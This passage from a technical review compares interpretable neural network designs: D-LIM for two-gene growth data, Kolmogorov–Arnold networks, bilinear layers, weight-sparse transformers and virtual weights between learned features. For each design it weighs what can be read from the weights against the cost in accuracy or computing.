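Wang, Allauzen and colleagues (2026), in *D-LIM*, allow interactions but control where they happen. Their network predicts how fast cells grow when two genes carry mutations. Each mutation in the first gene gets one learned number φ₁, each mutation in the second gets one learned number φ₂, and a small neural network combines them:

growth = f(φ₁, φ₂)

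Wang and colleagues call these numbers effective phenotypes and treat them as stand-ins for unmeasured quantities such as enzyme activity. We can read the order of the mutations along each φ and the shape of the surface f. The scale, direction and spacing of φ are arbitrary, because f can compensate for any change in them.

The reading depends on f being smooth. An arbitrary f could fit any table of growth rates, because each pair of mutations has its own coordinates. The test is therefore whether a smooth f predicts growth rates for pairs the network hasn't seen.

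Wang and colleagues tested this by training on 70% of the pairs in each data set and predicting the rest. They compared D-LIM with a linear regression that gives each mutation one number and adds the numbers for the two mutations in a pair. For two genes, this regression can represent any additive function, so an additive neural network could not represent anything more. The flexible network in the table gives each mutation two numbers that don't belong to any particular gene. The table's values are correlations between predictions and measurements.

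| Data | Additive regression | D-LIM | Flexible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-enzyme pathway | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Simulated landscape with a single peak | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Simulated regulatory cascade | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bacterial sugar pathway, growth | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bacterial sugar pathway, epistasis | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Binding of two proteins | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
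| Yeast mutants in slightly different environments | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Yeast mutants in very different environments | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The constraint barely reduces D-LIM's accuracy. Leaving out interactions lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to a great deal, and nobody could have known how much without fitting both models.

Even an additive regression predicts epistasis with a correlation of 0.93, because Wang and colleagues define epistasis as the growth of the double mutant minus the growth of each single mutant. If a mutation's effect in otherwise normal cells differs from its average effect in cells that carry another mutation, the difference appears in every pair that contains that mutation, and a regression can learn it. Interactions in the averaged sense used in this report contain no additive part, so they make up only a small share of this "epistasis".

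The surface for the bacterial pathway showed growth rising and then falling as φ increased for one of the two enzymes, a pattern that a single score would have missed. This fits earlier evidence that a product of the pathway is toxic when it accumulates. Without the chemical that switches on the second gene, growth hardly changed with that gene's φ, as expected.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a poor fit is informative, because it means no smooth surface with one number per gene can explain the data. Their example is FOS and JUN, two proteins that bind directly to each other. D-LIM predicted binding strength well, but its predictions of epistasis had a correlation of only 0.22 with the measurements. They conclude that direct contact between proteins is too complicated to be described by two independent phenotypes.

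That is biologically plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. The R² was −17, whereas always predicting the average would have scored about 0, so something also went wrong in the fitting. Epistasis is also noisier than growth because it combines three measurements. The poor fit would be much more informative if a flexible network had fit the same values well, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

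The phenotypes were fairly stable across 30 retrained networks, with an average correlation between two networks' phenotypes of 0.87 for the bacterial data and 0.95 for the yeast data. But D-LIM normally starts training from phenotypes computed from the data, with similar mutations placed close together, so some of this agreement may come from a shared starting point.

Because the scale of φ is arbitrary, we can't tell which gene matters more by reading D-LIM. We have to run each gene through its actual mutations and measure how much the predicted growth changes. This sensitivity test is easy because f has only two inputs.

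### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on every edge, and its units only add up their inputs. When the example network is written as a KAN, the curves on the first edges leave their inputs unchanged, so one unit computes s = x1 + x2 and another computes t = x3. The edge from s to the output has a tent-shaped curve g, with g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1 and g(2) = 0. The edge from t multiplies by 0.5, so the output is y = g(s) + 0.5·t.

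The first KAN paper ranked edges by the average absolute size of their curves. In the example, this gives all three first-layer edges a score of 0.5. *KAN 2.0* (2024) abandoned the score because it is local, so it can rank a large curve highly even when all the later curves on its route are flat and it has no effect.

The replacement starts at the output and works backwards. Let E(i→j) be the standard deviation, over the data, of what the edge from i to j carries, and let N(j) be the standard deviation of the total at unit j. The output has a score of 1. Then

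edge score B(i→j) = A(j) · E(i→j) / N(j)

unit score A(i) = Σⱼ B(i→j)

The indices printed in *KAN 2.0* are inconsistent, so this version follows the paper's definitions. *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) describes the same procedure in words.

In the example network, N(y) is 0.56. The edge from s carries a standard deviation of 0.5 and the edge from t carries 0.25, so s scores 0.5/0.56 = 0.89 and t scores 0.25/0.56 = 0.45. At s, the edge from x1 carries 0.5 out of a total of 0.71, so x1 scores 0.89 × 0.5/0.71 = 0.63, and x2 scores the same. The edge from x3 is the only one entering t, so x3 keeps the full 0.45. The squares of the three scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, equal to the Shapley shares found earlier. They match because the signals entering each unit are independent, so their variances add, and because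 each input and unit has only one outgoing edge.

Rescaling also leaves the new score unchanged. If we make the curve from x3 a hundred times larger and shrink the next one to compensate, E and N at t both grow by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays the same. *KAN 2.0* tested the score on the function (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)², in which all four inputs matter equally. In the trained network, the old score ranked x3 and x4 above x1 and x2, while the new one gave all four inputs equal scores.

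But the new score can no longer be read from the weights alone, because E and N come from running the network on data. Like Garson's algorithm, it also counts paths in full even when they cancel. The earlier input x4, whose two paths nearly cancel, would score about 18, far above x3.

The score also can't show whether inputs interact. If we replace the tent with a straight line of slope 0.71, x1 and x2 no longer interact, but every score stays the same. The curves themselves are more useful here than any score computed from them, because a unit that adds x1 and x2 can make them interact only if the curve after it is bent. But a bent curve doesn't guarantee an interaction, because the effects of several bends can cancel. For example, (x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² applies a bent curve to both the sum and the difference of the inputs, but it equals 2·x1² + 2·x2², which contains no interaction.

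Even a simple product can be hard to recognise in a trained KAN. One trained on x·y learned it as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and *KAN 2.0* added multiplication units to make such cases clearer. *KAN 2.0* also uses the second derivatives of the whole network, a sensitivity test, to find out which inputs combine additively.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer goes further and builds every hidden unit from a product. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the formula

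g(x) = (Wx) ∘ (Vx)

Each unit forms two weighted sums of the inputs, one from W and one from V, and multiplies them together. There is no ReLU or sigmoid. If unit k has an outgoing weight uₖ, multiplying out the brackets shows that the output contains xᵢ·xⱼ with the coefficient

Σₖ uₖ (wₖᵢvₖⱼ + wₖⱼvₖᵢ)

This is the interaction between the two inputs, computed entirely from the weights. For inputs of 0 or 1, the example network needs only two such units. The first multiplies x1 − x2 by itself, and the second multiplies x3 by itself:

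y = (x1 − x2)² + 0.5·x3²

The coefficient of x1·x2 is 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2. This matches the value we got earlier by running the network four times and taking the difference. The coefficients of x1·x3 and x2·x3 are zero. NID gave x1 and x2 a score of 3 whether or not they interacted, but this coefficient would be zero if they didn't interact.

A single entry of W still has no meaning on its own, because we can multiply a unit's row in W by 100 and divide its row in V by 100 without changing the output. This rescaling leaves the coefficients unchanged because each one contains the product of an entry from W and an entry from V.

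A layer with many inputs has too many coefficients to read one by one. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses eigendecomposition, a standard procedure that rewrites the table of coefficients as a weighted sum of squares. For the example network, it finds the directions x1 − x2 and x3. If only a few squares have large weights, a reader can understand the layer from a few directions. Pearce and colleagues report finding such structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and say that bilinear layers performed competitively with ordinary ones. *Weight-based Decomposition* adds that weight decay and noise during training made the directions easier to interpret, so a bilinear design alone doesn't guarantee a readable result.

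Reading interactions from the weights is exact only for a single layer and its own inputs. One bilinear layer can't represent the lamp with three switches, because that requires a product of three inputs. Two layers can, but the second layer's coefficients describe interactions between the first layer's units, not between genes. The coefficients also don't show which inputs occur together in the data, so the coefficient for two genes that are never active together can be very large without affecting any prediction.

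### Transformers with few weights

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers with ordinary hidden layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

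To find the part of a model that does a particular job, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a set of on/off switches, one per unit, to mean-ablate as many units as possible while the model still solved the task. They stopped at a loss of 0.15, which means the model gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The part of the model that remained is called a circuit.

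Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine edges. One unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The main components of this circuit have 41 edges in the whole model, so it is realistic to find them by following the weights. A circuit that tracks nested brackets was harder, because its components have 283 edges.

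The bracket circuit nevertheless provided the most convincing evidence, because it predicted a mistake. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the circuits didn't always describe what the full model does. In one test, Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model does this, yet the procedure found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 units compared with about ten for the real pronoun task.

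In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person, and many behaved that way. When both people had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

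Drori blames the search for circuits rather than sparse training, because a procedure that may switch off any combination of units can build something new out of those that remain. Drori also set the removed units to zero because that gave smaller circuits, and thinks that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, might have been more faithful. The criticism therefore doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' circuits, but it shows that small size and good performance aren't enough to establish that a circuit is faithful.

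Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the predictions change. A language model then proposes a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To check the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, which should undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should undo at most 25%. The rule can apply to at most half of the text, and it has to work on text that wasn't used to choose it.

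| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range of 12 to 31%, which doesn't match these results. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights still had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a role that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also acknowledge that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. They found the rules by ablation, without using the size of the weight, so even the best evidence that single weights have a meaning comes from a sensitivity test.

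### Weights between learned features

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is an attempt to make an existing dense model readable instead of training a sparse one. As in the Geneformer study, a second network supplies the features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Researchers can then compute a "virtual weight" between any two features, which measures how strongly one feature, when active, raises or lowers another through the running total that the layers share.

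Many of these weights arise only because the features' directions overlap. A model has far more features than its running total has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. For instance, three features in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If we spread them evenly, each has a weight of −0.5 to each of the others, whether or not the concepts are related. Anthropic calls a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

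In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of pieces of text. Anthropic therefore reweighted the connections by how often their two features are active together. One way to do this is to multiply each weight by the average activation of its source feature on text where its target feature is also active, so that a weight between features that are never active together scores zero. Like the earlier correction for how much a unit's activation varies, this reweighting requires data. Gao and colleagues describe the raw weights between features as quite noisy and note that circuit tracing must analyze each prompt separately to get clean circuits.

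*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examined these weights in a one-layer transformer. It measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, called the weight's effectiveness, and whether removing the weight (ablation) makes the predictions worse or better. Effectiveness is a quick estimate of the effect of ablation.

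When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effect is usually tiny because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place.

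The largest weights were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but overall, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The cancellation between paths described earlier for an invented model also occurred in a trained one, in a feature that responds to line breaks. A second path through attention almost completely cancelled the feature's largest positive weights, which came from positions in the text. This left a roughly constant signal, although the weights alone suggest that the feature depends on position.

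Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1, or about 11%. Most virtual weights can therefore be removed, but the rest are still too many to read. The original model has 2.9 million weights and the version with virtual weights has 331 million, so the 15% left after the larger cut number about 50 million.

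### What the designs cost

| Design | What one can read | Reported cost | What still needs a sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive network | A curve for each input | Correlation lower by 0.01 to 0.29 than D-LIM's | Interactions that the design leaves out |
| D-LIM | Order of mutations, shape of the surface | Correlation within about 0.01 of a flexible network's | Which gene matters more |
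| KAN | The curve on each edge | No general figure | Importance of inputs, interactions |
| Bilinear layer | Pairwise coefficients within one layer | Performance described as competitive | Effects across several layers |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Which connections exist | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | What a circuit or weight does |
| Virtual weights | Direct links between features | About 100 times as many weights in the tiny model | Which links have any effect |

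The figures for additive networks come from the linear regression in the D-LIM study, so they apply only to data on pairs of mutations and on mutants paired with environments.

Sparse transformers are too inefficient to use for the largest language models, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They have tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the great advantage of sparse weights is that they leave no interference weights, an advantage that virtual weights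 can't provide.

Computing is a smaller obstacle for biologists. D-LIM trains on the bacterial data in about 15 seconds, so even a thousandfold increase would bring training time to only a few hours. A visible neural network already has few connections, but it doesn't restrict how signals combine. Using bilinear units for the narrowest processes would let a researcher read the interactions between genes at each of those units, though not how much each process contributes to the final prediction.
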